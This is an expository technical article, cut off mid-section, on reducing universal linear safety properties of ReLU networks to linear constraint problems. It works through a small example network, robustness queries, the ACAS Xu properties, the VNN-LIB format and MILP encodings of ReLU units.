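# Reducing universal linear safety properties of ReLU networks to linear constraint problems

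## ReLU networks, linear constraints and universal properties

Researchers in neural network verification try to prove that a trained network behaves as required on every input from a specified set. Much of the work deals with networks of ReLU units, which compute piecewise linear functions, and with requirements made up of linear inequalities. In this case, the requirement holds exactly when none of a finite collection of systems of linear inequalities has a solution. A solution to any of them gives an input that breaks the requirement. Fast algorithms for solving such systems have existed for decades.

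People want these proofs because networks are now used in cars, clinics and power grids, and a test examines only the inputs the tester picked. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, points out that simulations and heuristic algorithms never guarantee safety, since the conditions under which a seemingly sound network fails often look arbitrary. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, make the same point about testing and about adversarial attacks, which deliberately search for inputs that fool a network. A proof covers the whole set of inputs, but only for the requirement as written. Bollig (2026), in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, remarks that it is extremely hard to write down in formulas when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who managed it would probably no longer need the network.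 Simpler requirements can be written as formulas, for instance that a small change to the picture does not change the answer.

### Layers, weights and the ReLU

A feed-forward neural network is a stack of layers through which numbers pass in one direction. Each layer holds a number of units. A unit takes the numbers v1, ..., vk from the layer before, multiplies each by a constant (its weight), adds up the products and adds one more constant (the bias):

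z = w1·v1 + ... + wk·vk + b

It then applies an activation function to z and outputs the result. Training sets the weights and biases, which verification then treats as constants. These are normally rational numbers, so that a computer can store them exactly, while the inputs may be any real numbers.

The rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), is an activation function that keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In a ReLU network, every unit applies either ReLU or no activation function. Definitions differ on the last layer. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) applies ReLU to the outputs too, so no output can be negative, while Bollig's definition lets output units have no activation function. The difference matters little, because z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z), so a pair of ReLU units can always replace a unit that has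 no activation function.

The following network is small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, two ReLU units and one plain output unit:

- z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2
- h1 = ReLU(z1) and h2 = ReLU(z2)
- y = h1 + h2

All the network's weights are 1 or −1 and all its biases are 0. For the input (0.5, −0.2), the sums are z1 = 0.3 and z2 = 0.7, both positive, so y = 1. For (−0.5, 0.8), the sums are 0.3 and −1.3, so the second unit outputs 0 and y = 0.3.

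### Linear constraints and linear programs

A linear constraint is an equation or inequality between weighted sums of variables and constants. For example, 3·x1 − x2 ≤ 5 is a linear constraint, but x1·x2 ≤ 5 is not, because it multiplies two variables. The points that satisfy a finite list of linear constraints (with ≤, ≥ or =) form a polyhedron. The inputs of the example network fill a square, the polyhedron defined by x1 ≥ −1, x1 ≤ 1, x2 ≥ −1 and x2 ≤ 1.

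A linear program (LP) is the problem of finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum over a polyhedron. In its simplest form, the problem is only to decide whether the polyhedron contains any point. Known algorithms solve every linear program in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Deciding whether a solution exists still takes polynomial time when some of the inequalities are strict (< instead of ≤).

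A ReLU unit does not fit into this format as it stands. Polyhedra have no dents: the straight line between two points of a polyhedron never leaves it. The pairs (z, h) with h = ReLU(z) include (−1, 0) and (1, 1), but not the point halfway between them, (0, 0.5), since ReLU(0) = 0. No list of linear constraints on z and h can therefore describe the unit exactly. Two lists can:

- on: z ≥ 0 and h = z
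- off: z ≤ 0 and h = 0

Both lists allow z = 0, but the overlap is harmless because both give h = 0 there. When a definition must assign each input to exactly one case, the usual convention is to count a unit with z = 0 as off.

### Why the network is linear once the on/off states are fixed

An activation pattern is a record of which ReLU units are on and which are off. Once somebody fixes the pattern, every ReLU in the network becomes either "copy the number" or "output zero", and both are linear. Weighted sums of weighted sums are again weighted sums, so each output becomes a single weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. (Mathematicians call such a function affine; the verification literature mostly says linear.)

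In a network with several layers, the argument has to go through the layers in order. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, work through a network with two inputs, p and q, and two layers of three ReLU units. They take the pattern in which the first two units of each layer are on and the third is off. The first layer's units receive p, q and −q, so the pattern requires p > 0 and q > 0, and the layer outputs p, q and 0. The second layer's units then receive q − p, q and 0, so the pattern also requires q > p. The output unit subtracts the second value from the first, giving (q − p) − q = −p. The network therefore computes −p wherever 0 < p < q. The second layer's condition q > p is linear in the inputs only because the pattern already fixes which first-layer units are on.

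Every input produces exactly one pattern, so the regions for different patterns do not overlap and together cover all inputs. Many patterns never occur. The six-unit network of Stargalla and colleagues has 64 possible on/off patterns, but its inputs produce only seven of them.

In the example network all four patterns occur. The two diagonals of the square cut it into four triangles, one for each pattern:

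| h1 | h2 | Inputs | Formula for y | Largest y in the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x1 + x2 > 0, x1 − x2 > 0 (right triangle) | 2·x1 | 2 |
| on | off | x1 + x2 > 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 (top) | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| off | on | x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 − x2 > 0 (bottom) | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| off | off | x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 (left) | 0 | 0 |

Each entry in the last column is the optimal value of a small linear program. The true maximum of y over the square is the largest of these four values, 2, and the network reaches it along the whole edge x1 = 1.

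### Universal linear safety properties

Claims about a network's inputs can be existential or universal. A single input, such as (1, 0), is enough to prove the existential claim "there exists an input in the square with y = 2". Proving the universal claim "for all inputs in the square, y ≤ 2" takes more than checking finitely many inputs.

A universal linear safety property is a claim that, for all inputs that meet certain linear constraints, the outputs of fixed networks meet a Boolean combination of linear constraints (constraints joined by "and", "or" and "not"). The claim may concern several inputs at once, as in "if x1 rises and x2 stays the same, y does not fall", which compares two inputs to the same network. The definition excludes claims about what would happen if the weights changed, because unknown weights would multiply unknown values and the constraints would no longer be linear.

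One can prove a universal claim by showing that it has no counterexample. "All inputs are safe" means the same as "no unsafe input exists", and Bollig's notes introduce "for all" as an abbreviation for "not, there exists, not". The safety property has the form "if the input lies in the region, then the output is safe", so it fails exactly when some input lies in the region and has an unsafe output. The violation query is the search for such an input, and any input that answers it is a counterexample.

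Take the property that y ≤ 2 for all inputs in the square. The violation query asks for x1 and x2 between −1 and 1 with y > 2. Since y has four formulas, there are four cases:

- Both units on: 2·x1 > 2 would need x1 > 1, which lies outside the square.
- Only h1 on: x1 + x2 > 2 is impossible when neither input exceeds 1.
- Only h2 on: x1 − x2 > 2 is impossible when x1 is at most 1 and x2 at least −1.
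- Both units off: 0 > 2 is false.

The search finds no counterexample in any of the four cases, which proves the property for all of the infinitely many inputs in the square. In this example, the bounds of the square are enough to rule out a counterexample. In most networks, the proof also needs the on/off conditions, since a formula can take large values outside the region where it applies.

If the property were y ≤ 1.5 instead, the first case would have a solution. At x1 = 1, x2 = 0, both units are on and y = 2, which anyone can confirm by running the network once. Refuting a property takes only one such input, but proving it requires showing that the search missed nothing, and a network with k ReLU units may have up to 2^k activation patterns to cover.

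### Other names for the same problem

The literature has several names for this problem. Sälzer and Lange study *reachability*, the problem of deciding whether a network has an input that satisfies given linear constraints and produces an output that satisfies other given linear constraints. If the output constraints describe the dangerous outputs, a safety property holds when no such input exists. Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, instead compute the full set of outputs that the network can produce, which is a union of polyhedra, and check whether it intersects the unsafe region. For the example network, that set is the interval from 0 to 2.

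*Verification of an interval property*, the term used in Wurm's 2024 paper, takes the same three ingredients as reachability but asks whether *all* permitted inputs lead to outputs that meet the output constraints. With the output constraint y ≤ 1, the answer for the example network is yes for reachability, because some inputs produce at most 1, and no for verification, because others produce more. The opposite of verification is reachability of outputs that *break* the constraints, not reachability under the same constraints. An output breaks a list of constraints if it breaks any one of them, so verifying a safe set such as 0 ≤ y ≤ 2 takes two searches, one for y < 0 and one for y > 2. The strict inequalities come from negating the original constraints.

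Bollig works with *neural network logic*, a formal language that combines linear inequalities with "and", "or", "not", quantifiers and statements of the form "network N turns input x into output y". Universal linear safety properties belong to its universal fragment, which consists of the negations of purely existential sentences. Wurm (2026) describes the same class as the properties with a single block of "for all" quantifiers over the inputs to a fixed network, and warns that properties in this class can be equally hard to check but mean quite different things. A sentence such as "for every output there is an input that produces it" falls outside the fragment because it combines "for all" with "there exists".

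*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) proves that verification and reachability are equivalent. The construction encodes a Boolean combination of output constraints in a somewhat larger network with one extra input and a single output, so a tool that accepts only one formulation can also handle the other.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and returns a verdict. It is sound if it never declares a false property true. Testing is not a sound way to verify a property. For example, the claim that y ≤ 1.99 throughout the square is false, but the inputs that violate it form a thin strip along the edge x1 = 1, about 0.25 per cent of the area. A tester who draws a hundred inputs uniformly at random has about a 78 per cent chance of missing the strip entirely and wrongly declaring the network safe.

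A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it settles every query it accepts. A sound verifier need not be complete. In the example, a verifier could bound the two units separately, find that neither h1 nor h2 exceeds 2, and correctly conclude with little computation that y ≤ 4. But h1 reaches 2 only at the corner (1, 1) and h2 only at (1, −1), so they never reach 2 together. Bounding the units separately doesn't account for this, so the verifier must return "unknown" for the query y ≤ 2.

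Checking all four patterns, as above, is sound and complete as long as the arithmetic is exact. *Reluplex* (2017), an early solver for properties of ReLU networks, avoids checking every pattern where possible. It assigns a unit the state on or off only when it has to, and tries the other state if the first leads to a contradiction.

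## Writing a safety property as linear constraints

A solver can search for a counterexample only after somebody has defined exactly what counts as one. The requirement usually starts out as a sentence in ordinary language, and turning it into a violation query takes four steps:

1. Fix the input region: which inputs does the claim cover, and in which units?
2. Fix the safe outputs: what may the network output on those inputs?
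3. Write both as linear inequalities, then negate the output part to get the violation query.
4. Test the query on inputs with a known status before running a solver on it.

Negating the output part turns ≤ into > and < into ≥, and swaps "and" with "or". The input region stays the same. In the table, y_c is the score of class c.

| Claim | Safe outputs | Output part of the violation query |
|---|---|---|
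| Upper bound | y ≤ t | y > t |
| Range | l ≤ y ≤ u | y < l, or y > u |
| Class c scores highest | y_c > y_j for every rival j | y_j ≥ y_c for at least one rival j |
| Class c never scores highest | y_c < y_j for at least one rival j | y_c ≥ y_j for every rival j |
| If A holds, B holds | not A, or B | A and not B |

Each alternative in a violation query needs its own search, as with the range 0 ≤ y ≤ 2 in the previous section. Checking that class c scores highest therefore takes one search per rival class, while checking that class c never scores highest takes a single search with more inequalities.

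### Bounds on the output

The property y ≤ 2 from the previous section is an output bound, the simplest kind of claim. Many practical requirements are also output bounds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the test problems of an annual contest between verifiers. In one group of problems, the networks replace a database index. Each specification is a list of interval pairs, and the network must map every input in the first interval of a pair to an output in the second.

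A bound may also depend on the input. For example, "y stays within 0.1 of 2·x1" is a linear claim because it means 2·x1 − 0.1 ≤ y ≤ 2·x1 + 0.1. Its violation query has two alternatives, one for each inequality. In the example network, the claim holds throughout the right triangle, where y equals 2·x1, and fails at (−1, 0), where y is 0 and 2·x1 is −2. The competition has a problem set of this kind, in which the output of a network that steers a taxiing aircraft must stay inside a band around the output of a simpler linear controller.

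Some requirements are not linear. In another of the competition's problem sets, networks predict the settings of a power grid, and these settings must obey physical laws that contain sines, cosines and squares. The proposers built these formulas into the network as extra layers, so the property became a simple bound on how far the settings violate the laws. This makes the query easy to write, but the extended network is no longer a ReLU network, so the reduction to linear constraints no longer applies exactly.

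### Local robustness

A classifier computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. It is locally robust at an input if its decision stays the same for all inputs within a given distance of that input.

We can turn the example network into a classifier by removing the output unit and using the two hidden units as class scores, y1 = h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and y2 = h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2). At the point (0.5, 0.4), the scores are 0.9 and 0.1, so the network predicts class 1.

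What "within a given distance" means depends on how one measures distance. Under the maximum norm, the distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any single coordinate. The inputs within distance r of a point c then form a box, which takes two inequalities per input:

c_i − r ≤ x_i ≤ c_i + r

For (0.5, 0.4) and r = 0.3, the box is 0.2 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.8 and 0.1 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.7. If the box extends beyond the set of possible inputs, the query should also include the limits of that set. Otherwise the solver may return an impossible input, such as an image with negative brightness.

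The other common choice adds up the absolute differences over all coordinates. An absolute value is not linear, but one extra variable d_i per input gets round this:

- d_i ≥ x_i − c_i and d_i ≥ c_i − x_i, for every input i
- d_1 + ... + d_m ≤ r

The first line forces each d_i to be at least the absolute difference. A solver can choose a larger d_i, but that only makes the second line harder to satisfy, so the constraints allow exactly the x-values within distance r. Bollig uses case distinctions to set each extra variable equal to the absolute difference. A search for a counterexample doesn't need these cases unless the query requires two inputs to be *at least* some distance apart. A solver could then satisfy the constraints with inputs that are too close together by choosing a d_i larger than the absolute difference.

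One could avoid the extra variables by writing one inequality for every combination of signs. With two inputs, this gives four inequalities, such as (x1 − 0.5) + (x2 − 0.4) ≤ r. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, it gives 2^784 inequalities, while the method with extra variables uses 784 extra variables and 1,569 inequalities. A ball defined by Euclidean (straight-line) distance has a curved surface, so no finite list of linear constraints describes it exactly.

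The same radius covers different inputs under different norms. For example, the claim that y1 stays above 0.1 near (0.5, 0.4) holds for radii below 0.4 under the maximum norm, because both inputs can drop by the radius r at once, which lowers x1 + x2 to 0.9 − 2r. Under the 1-norm, which adds the absolute differences, the sum can fall only to 0.9 − r, so the claim holds for radii below 0.8.

### At what radius the example classifier fails

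Robustness at (0.5, 0.4) requires y1 > y2 for all inputs in the box. Since y2 is the only other output, the violation query contains one output inequality, y2 ≥ y1.

For any maximum-norm radius r below 0.4, every input in the box satisfies x2 ≥ 0.4 − r > 0 and x1 + x2 ≥ 0.9 − 2r > 0.1. The first unit is therefore on, and y1 = x1 + x2. The second score is either 0 or x1 − x2. The first score is greater in both cases, because x1 + x2 is positive and exceeds x1 − x2 by 2·x2, which is also positive, so the network assigns class 1 to every input in the box.

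At radius 0.4 the box reaches the line x2 = 0, where the two sums are equal. The classes tie at the point (0.5, 0), for example, where y1 = y2 = 0.5. At radius 0.5 the box contains (0.5, −0.1), where y1 = 0.4 and y2 = 0.6, so class 2 wins.

A solver could also have found the threshold of 0.4. The boxes for different radii are nested, so robustness at one radius implies robustness at every smaller one, and a binary search over r can approximate the threshold. *Reluplex* suggests this method and reports tests on five inputs to an aircraft network. Three were robust at radius 0.1, but a fourth stopped being robust somewhere between 0.025 and 0.05. No single radius suits every input, and the paper concludes that engineers have to set an acceptable threshold for each input.

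With more classes, only the output part grows. For a network that classifies images from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, that part has 99 inequalities joined by "or".

### Conditions and rankings

In an if-then claim, a condition on the inputs becomes part of the input region. The networks that Collins Aerospace contributed to the competition estimate the remaining lifetime of a mechanical component from sensor readings. Some of their properties require the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the readings lie in certain ranges. The sensor ranges form the input region, and the expected range is an ordinary output bound.

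If a property has a condition on the outputs, the violation query includes that condition along with the negated conclusion. For example, take the claim "whenever y1 ≥ 1, y2 ≤ 1" over the whole square. A counterexample must have y1 ≥ 1 and y2 > 1, so y1 + y2 > 2. The previous section showed that h1 + h2 never exceeds 2 in the square, so the claim holds.

Ranking properties compare scores in pairs. The claim that class c is among the two highest fails if two or more other classes score as high as c or higher. The violation query therefore has one alternative for each pair of other classes, or 36 for ten classes, and each alternative contains two inequalities. Rankings require no new kind of constraint, though the number of alternatives grows quickly for more elaborate ones.

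### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-known properties in this field concern ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its original design used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. A prototype replaced the table with 45 neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. *Reluplex* introduced ten properties for these networks.

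Each network receives five numbers: the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to the intruder, the intruder's heading relative to that of one's own aircraft, and the speeds v_own and v_int of the two aircraft. It has 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers and outputs five scores, one for each possible advisory: clear of conflict (COC), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3 degrees per second. The system follows the advisory with the lowest score, whereas classifiers usually pick the highest.

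Two further quantities, the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, determine which of the 45 networks is used. A condition such as "if the previous advice was weak left" therefore selects the networks on which to run the query and adds no inequality to it.

Property 1 is a bound. If the intruder is far away and much slower than one's own aircraft, the score for clear of conflict stays below a fixed threshold. With constants a, b, c and t:

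- Region: ρ ≥ a, v_own ≥ b, v_int ≤ c, with every input inside its permitted range
- Safe: s_COC < t
- Violation: s_COC ≥ t

Property 2 is a ranking. Under similar conditions, clear of conflict never has the highest score, which would make it the worst possible advice. The region has the same form as before, and a violation has to satisfy four output inequalities at once:

- s_COC ≥ s_weak left
- s_COC ≥ s_weak right
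- s_COC ≥ s_strong left
- s_COC ≥ s_strong right

Properties 3 and 4 forbid the advice "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead. The network gives the advice with the lowest score, so clear of conflict violates these properties when it scores lowest. They therefore need the same four comparisons with ≤ in place of ≥, and using the wrong direction would mean verifying a different requirement.

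Property 8 requires the network to choose either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" when the vertical separation is large and the previous advice was "weak left". The network violates it if one of the other three scores is less than or equal to both the "clear of conflict" and "weak left" scores, so there are three alternatives, each with two inequalities. The solver found a counterexample, an input on which the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already indicated the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

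*Reluplex* found counterexamples to Property 2 for 35 networks, but the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advice, so an aircraft that is already turning may be told to keep turning even when the intruder is far away. The solver's results were correct, but the property was stricter than necessary. The competition still runs all ten properties, as 186 separate queries limited to 116 seconds each, while the original runs took from seconds to days.

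### The VNN-LIB format

VNN-LIB is a text format for violation queries that different verifiers can read. The network itself sits in a separate file, normally in ONNX, a common format for trained networks. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, define the current version. Robustness of the example classifier at (0.5, 0.4) with radius 0.3 looks like this (a complete file also opens with a line for the version number):

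```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.2))
(assert (<= X[0] 0.8))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.1))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.7))
(assert (>= Y[1] Y[0]))
```

The operator comes before the terms it compares, and indices start at zero, so Y[0] is the score of class 1. A query is satisfiable if some input makes all the assertions true at once. This query is unsatisfiable, so the property holds. With the bounds for radius 0.5, the query is satisfiable, and a solver might return (0.5, −0.1).

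VNN-LIB has "and" and "or" but lacks "not" and "if-then", so whoever writes a query has to negate the property by hand. It also allows two variables to be multiplied, so a parser can accept a file whose property is nonlinear and doesn't fit the reduction.

The word "real" lets the solver treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, although a computer will run it with rounded ones. Roy and colleagues introduced it because many solvers already did this without disclosing it. An author who wants a guarantee about the rounded computation declares a type such as float32 instead.

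Version 1.0 allowed only one network with a single input and a single output, each of which could hold many numbers. It had no formal grammar, so tools accepted incompatible variants. Version 2.0 allows several inputs and outputs, constraints on values inside the network, and several networks in one query. The keyword "equal-to" declares that two networks are the same, which is useful for claims about pairs of inputs. The keyword "isomorphic-to" declares that two networks have the same structure but different weights, for instance before and after retraining. Solvers can use these declarations to apply results about one network to the other. In version 1.0, users had to merge the networks into one file, so the file they verified was not the one they deployed.

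Adoption of version 2.0 has been quick. According to Ladner and colleagues, all 24 problem sets in the main track of the 2026 competition were available in both versions 1.0 and 2.0, and four in the extended track were available only in 2.0. Two of those four compare ACAS Xu runs or networks with each other. The organisers want to drop version 1.0 next year.

### Common mistakes and how to detect them

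A solver checks only the query as written, and a badly written query often produces the hoped-for answer. The tests in this part take minutes and need at most a trivial solver run.

If no input satisfies the region's constraints, there is no counterexample, so every claim about the region is true. Swapping two numbers by mistake is enough to cause this, since no input satisfies both x1 ≥ 0.8 and x1 ≤ 0.2. The symptom is a very fast proof. Running the query again without the output constraints should return "satisfiable" if the region contains an input. If-then claims with a condition on the outputs need the same test with that condition left in. For example, "whenever y1 > 2, class 2 wins" holds in the example network only because y1 never exceeds 2 in the square, and testing the input region alone would not reveal this.

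**"And" instead of "or".** An input satisfies a VNN-LIB query only if all the separate assertions hold. Suppose a query for a three-class classifier compares class 1 with each of its two rivals in separate assertions. The solver then searches for an input on which both rivals match or beat class 1. Scores of 5, 6 and 1 violate the property because class 2 wins, but they don't satisfy the query because class 3 scores below class 1. Putting both comparisons in one assertion, joined by "or", fixes the mistake. An input that the network is known to misclassify makes a good test, because it must satisfy a correct query whose input region contains it.

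**Wrong scaling.** Engineers usually rescale inputs before passing them to a network, and the query has to use the rescaled units. If a network takes distances in kilometres and someone writes ρ ≥ 10,000 meaning metres, the proof covers only intruders at least 10,000 kilometres away. The competition's vision-transformer problems use a radius of 1/255, while its traffic-sign problems use radii from 1 to 15. These radii are comparable only if pixel values run from 0 to 1 in the vision-transformer problems and from 0 to 255 in the traffic-sign problems. Confusing the two scales makes a region 255 times too narrow or too wide.

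When the preprocessing is u = (x − m)/s, a radius r in the original units becomes r/s. If s differs between input coordinates, a cube becomes a box with unequal sides. It is safer to include the preprocessing in the network as a first layer, which is possible because the preprocessing is a weighted sum plus a constant. One can detect a conversion mistake by converting a recorded input as the query does, checking that it lies in the region, and comparing the network's output with the deployed system's.

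At radius 0.4 the example classifier reaches a tie at (0.5, 0), so whether it counts as robust depends on how ties are handled. Bollig defines the winner as the lowest-numbered class among those with the highest score. Under this rule class 1 wins the tie, a violation requires y2 > y1, and the classifier is robust at radius 0.4. More generally, if the classifier should output class c, the rule makes the violation y_j ≥ y_c for a class j numbered lower than c and y_j > y_c for one numbered higher. If a tie instead counts as a failure, the violation in the example is y2 ≥ y1 and the classifier is not robust at this radius.

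Ties can be common. In this example, ReLU is applied to both scores, so both are 0 throughout the left triangle, which is a quarter of the square. A counterexample with equal scores usually indicates this problem. Where rounding could break a tie either way, the property can require a margin between the scores. Requiring y1 ≥ y2 + 0.1 reduces the example classifier's radius from just under 0.4 to 0.35. Strict inequalities also cause practical trouble, since Agate, an entrant in the 2026 competition, could not yet read them.

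Classifiers often end with softmax, which turns scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Exponentials are not piecewise linear, so a solver for ReLU networks will reject the layer or approximate it. Because softmax never changes the order of the scores, one can remove it and compare the raw scores to check any claim about which class ranks highest.

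Claims about the probabilities themselves are not always linear in the scores. With two classes, "class 1 gets at least 90 per cent" means y1 − y2 ≥ ln 9, about 2.2, which is linear. With ten classes, the exact condition is not linear. Requiring y1 − y_j ≥ ln 81, about 4.4, for every rival class j guarantees 90 per cent, but a network can violate this stricter condition and still give class 1 at least 90 per cent. For a network with a single sigmoid output, which maps one score z to a value between 0 and 1, any fixed threshold on the output is equivalent to a threshold on z. For example, an output of at least 0.5 means z ≥ 0.

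### The objection to norm balls

Most published robustness properties use a small ball around a test image, and critics object that real failures happen outside these balls. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel can turn a black pixel white. On a scale from 0 to 1, that pixel changes by 1, which is 255 times the radius of 1/255, although a person would see the same scene. A sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels completely and leaves the rest unchanged. The proposal for the competition's traffic-sign problems lists occlusion as a driving hazard, yet all 45 of their specifications are maximum-norm balls.

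Larger balls do not solve this. Ladner and colleagues list results for image classifiers trained for provable robustness. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one type of network classified 84 per cent of test images correctly, and a verifier could prove robustness at radius 2/255 for 66 per cent. When the same design was trained for radius 8/255, the figures were 57 and 35 per cent. A ball wide enough to contain every stickered version of an image would also contain images of other objects, which the network should classify differently.

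The better reply is to change the shape of the region. Nothing in the reduction requires a ball, only linear constraints, and several realistic changes fit:

- **Brightness.** Every pixel becomes x_i = c_i + b, with one shared variable b between, say, −0.1 and 0.1. Contrast works too, as x_i = a·c_i + b, because the original pixel values c_i are constants.
- **Patches.** Pixels under the patch may take any permitted value and all others stay fixed, which gives a box. If the position is unknown, each position needs its own query, 576 of them for a patch of 5 by 5 pixels on an image of 28 by 28.

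Such regions can be far larger than any ball on which the property can be proved. In the example classifier, adding the same amount, up to 0.5, to both inputs of (0.5, 0.4) never changes the predicted class, even though the maximum-norm ball of radius 0.5 around that point contains a counterexample.

Rotation is harder, since pixel values do not depend linearly on the angle. One solution is to compute the lowest and highest value each pixel can take during the movement and use the resulting box. The competition's MetaRoom problems do this for a moving camera. The box contains every real view, so a proof is valid, but it also contains images that no camera position produces, so a counterexample may be spurious. The camera shifts by only a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by only 0.00025 degrees.

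Another solution puts a second network in front of the classifier to generate changed images from a few control values. The region then limits these values instead of the pixels. One set of problems uses this approach for slanted handwritten digits. A proof covers all images that the generator can produce from control values in the region, and its value depends on how well these images match real slanted digits. The exact reduction applies only if the combined network is a ReLU network, and in this set it is not, because it contains sigmoid units.

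These replies answer the objection only for changes that somebody has thought of and can describe with a few numbers. Much of the objection still applies to image classifiers, which can face attacks that nobody has described.

This concern matters less for controllers. Their inputs are physical quantities such as distances and speeds, so the natural region is the operating range, as in the ACAS Xu properties. Another set of competition problems, cersyve, covers the entire bounded state space of control tasks with two to six state variables. Those properties don't use a test point or radius, and whether the region is the right one depends on the machine's operating limits.

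## Turning the network and the negated property into one constraint problem

A violation query restricts a network's inputs and outputs but not the computation between them. A linear constraint solver cannot run the network, so the constraints must also describe that computation. Every solution to the combined system contains a counterexample, and every counterexample is part of a solution.

### Building the system

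The construction takes five steps:

1. Introduce a variable for every input and two variables for every ReLU unit, z for its weighted sum and h for its output. A unit without an activation function needs only one variable.
2. For every unit, add the equation that defines its weighted sum, z = w1·v1 + ... + wk·vk + b, where v1, ..., vk are the variables of the layer before.
3. For every ReLU unit, add a condition with two cases: either z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z ≤ 0 and h = 0.
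4. Add the linear constraints that define the input region.
5. Add the negated output constraints.

The equations in step 2 are linear because the weights are constants. If the negated property is a conjunction of linear inequalities, only step 3 adds nonlinear constraints, and without them a linear program could determine whether the property holds.

The variables for the hidden units keep the system small. Substituting each unit's formula into the next layer would eliminate them, but the formulas would grow exponentially with the number of layers. An ACAS Xu network has 5 inputs, six layers of 50 ReLU units and 5 outputs. Written in terms of the inputs alone, the formula for one output would contain 5·50^6, or about 78 billion, occurrences of input variables. With the hidden-unit variables, the system has 610 variables, 305 equations and 300 two-case conditions. The equations contain 13,000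 products, one for each connection.

Bollig proves that the translation into constraints has polynomial size, and Wurm improves this to linear size in Lemma 3.2 of the 2026 paper. Wurm's proof counts a constant amount of text per unit, which is right for the two-case condition but not for the weighted sums. Those get longer with every incoming connection, so the size is linear in the number of weights rather than the number of units. Doubling the width of every hidden layer roughly quadruples the number of products in the sums.

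### Why the system has a solution exactly when the property fails

Suppose first that the property fails, so some input in the region gives an unsafe output. Let each variable have the value that the network computes on this input. The equations and two-case conditions hold because they describe this computation, the input constraints hold because the input lies in the region, and the negated output constraints hold because the output is unsafe. These values therefore solve the system.

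Now suppose that the system has a solution. Given its input values, the first-layer equations allow only one value for each z, the value the network computes on those inputs. The two-case condition then allows only one h, namely max(0, z), which also matches the network. These h values are the inputs to the second layer, so the same argument applies there and in each later layer up to the outputs. The solution therefore contains an input in the region and the network's true output for it. This output is unsafe, so the property fails.

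The first half of the proof guarantees that the property holds if the system has no solution, and the second guarantees that any solution is a real counterexample. A relaxation admits some behaviours that the network cannot produce, so it keeps only the first guarantee.

*An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* (Lomuscio and Maganti, 2017) states this equivalence for mixed-integer linear programs and applies it to a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. The controller has four inputs (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular velocity), three hidden layers of 16 ReLU units, and two outputs that score a push to the right and a push to the left. One property requires the score for pushing right to exceed the score for pushing left by at least 100 whenever the cart is slow and near the centre and the pole leans 4 to 5 degrees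 to the right. The constraint problem is to find a state in this region where the difference is smaller. The solver found no solution, so the property holds.

### Three ways to write the two cases

Solvers differ in how they accept the two-case condition. For a network with k ReLU units, the main options are:

| Form | What the solver receives | Bounds on z needed? | Type of solver |
|---|---|---|---|
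| Logical "or" | One formula with k alternatives to decide | No | Satisfiability solver for linear arithmetic |
| 0/1 variable | One system with k whole-number variables | Yes | MILP solver |
| Pattern by pattern | Up to 2^k linear systems | No | LP solver |

Bollig's formula for a unit, "(z ≤ 0 and h = 0) or (z > 0 and h = z)", joins two cases with a logical "or". Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combine logical reasoning with arithmetic, accept such formulas directly, but general-purpose ones struggle with large networks. In *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, Ehlers (2017) therefore built a specialised solver that assigns states to some units and infers the states of others.

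**0/1 variable.** An MILP solver has no "or", but it does allow variables that must be 0 or 1. Let d be such a variable, and let l and u be numbers such that l ≤ z ≤ u for every input in the region, with l negative and u positive. Four inequalities then describe the unit:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ z − l·(1 − d)
- h ≤ u·d

If d = 1, the third inequality becomes h ≤ z. Together with h ≥ z, it gives h = z, and h ≥ 0 then makes z non-negative. The fourth becomes h ≤ u, which holds anyway. If d = 0, the fourth inequality becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0, and h ≥ z then makes z non-positive. The third becomes h ≤ z − l, which holds because h = 0 and z ≥ l. So d = 1 means on and d = 0 means off. Lomuscio and Maganti use the opposite convention, which matters when reading the on/off pattern from a solver's output.

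An LP solver can check the network **one activation pattern at a time**, as in the four cases of the first section. This is the simplest method for a tiny network, and the checks can run in parallel. It is infeasible for larger networks, since an ACAS Xu network has 2^300 possible patterns, about 2·10^90. Solvers for the other two forms try to rule out large groups of patterns at once.

### What the bounds are for, and what loose ones cost

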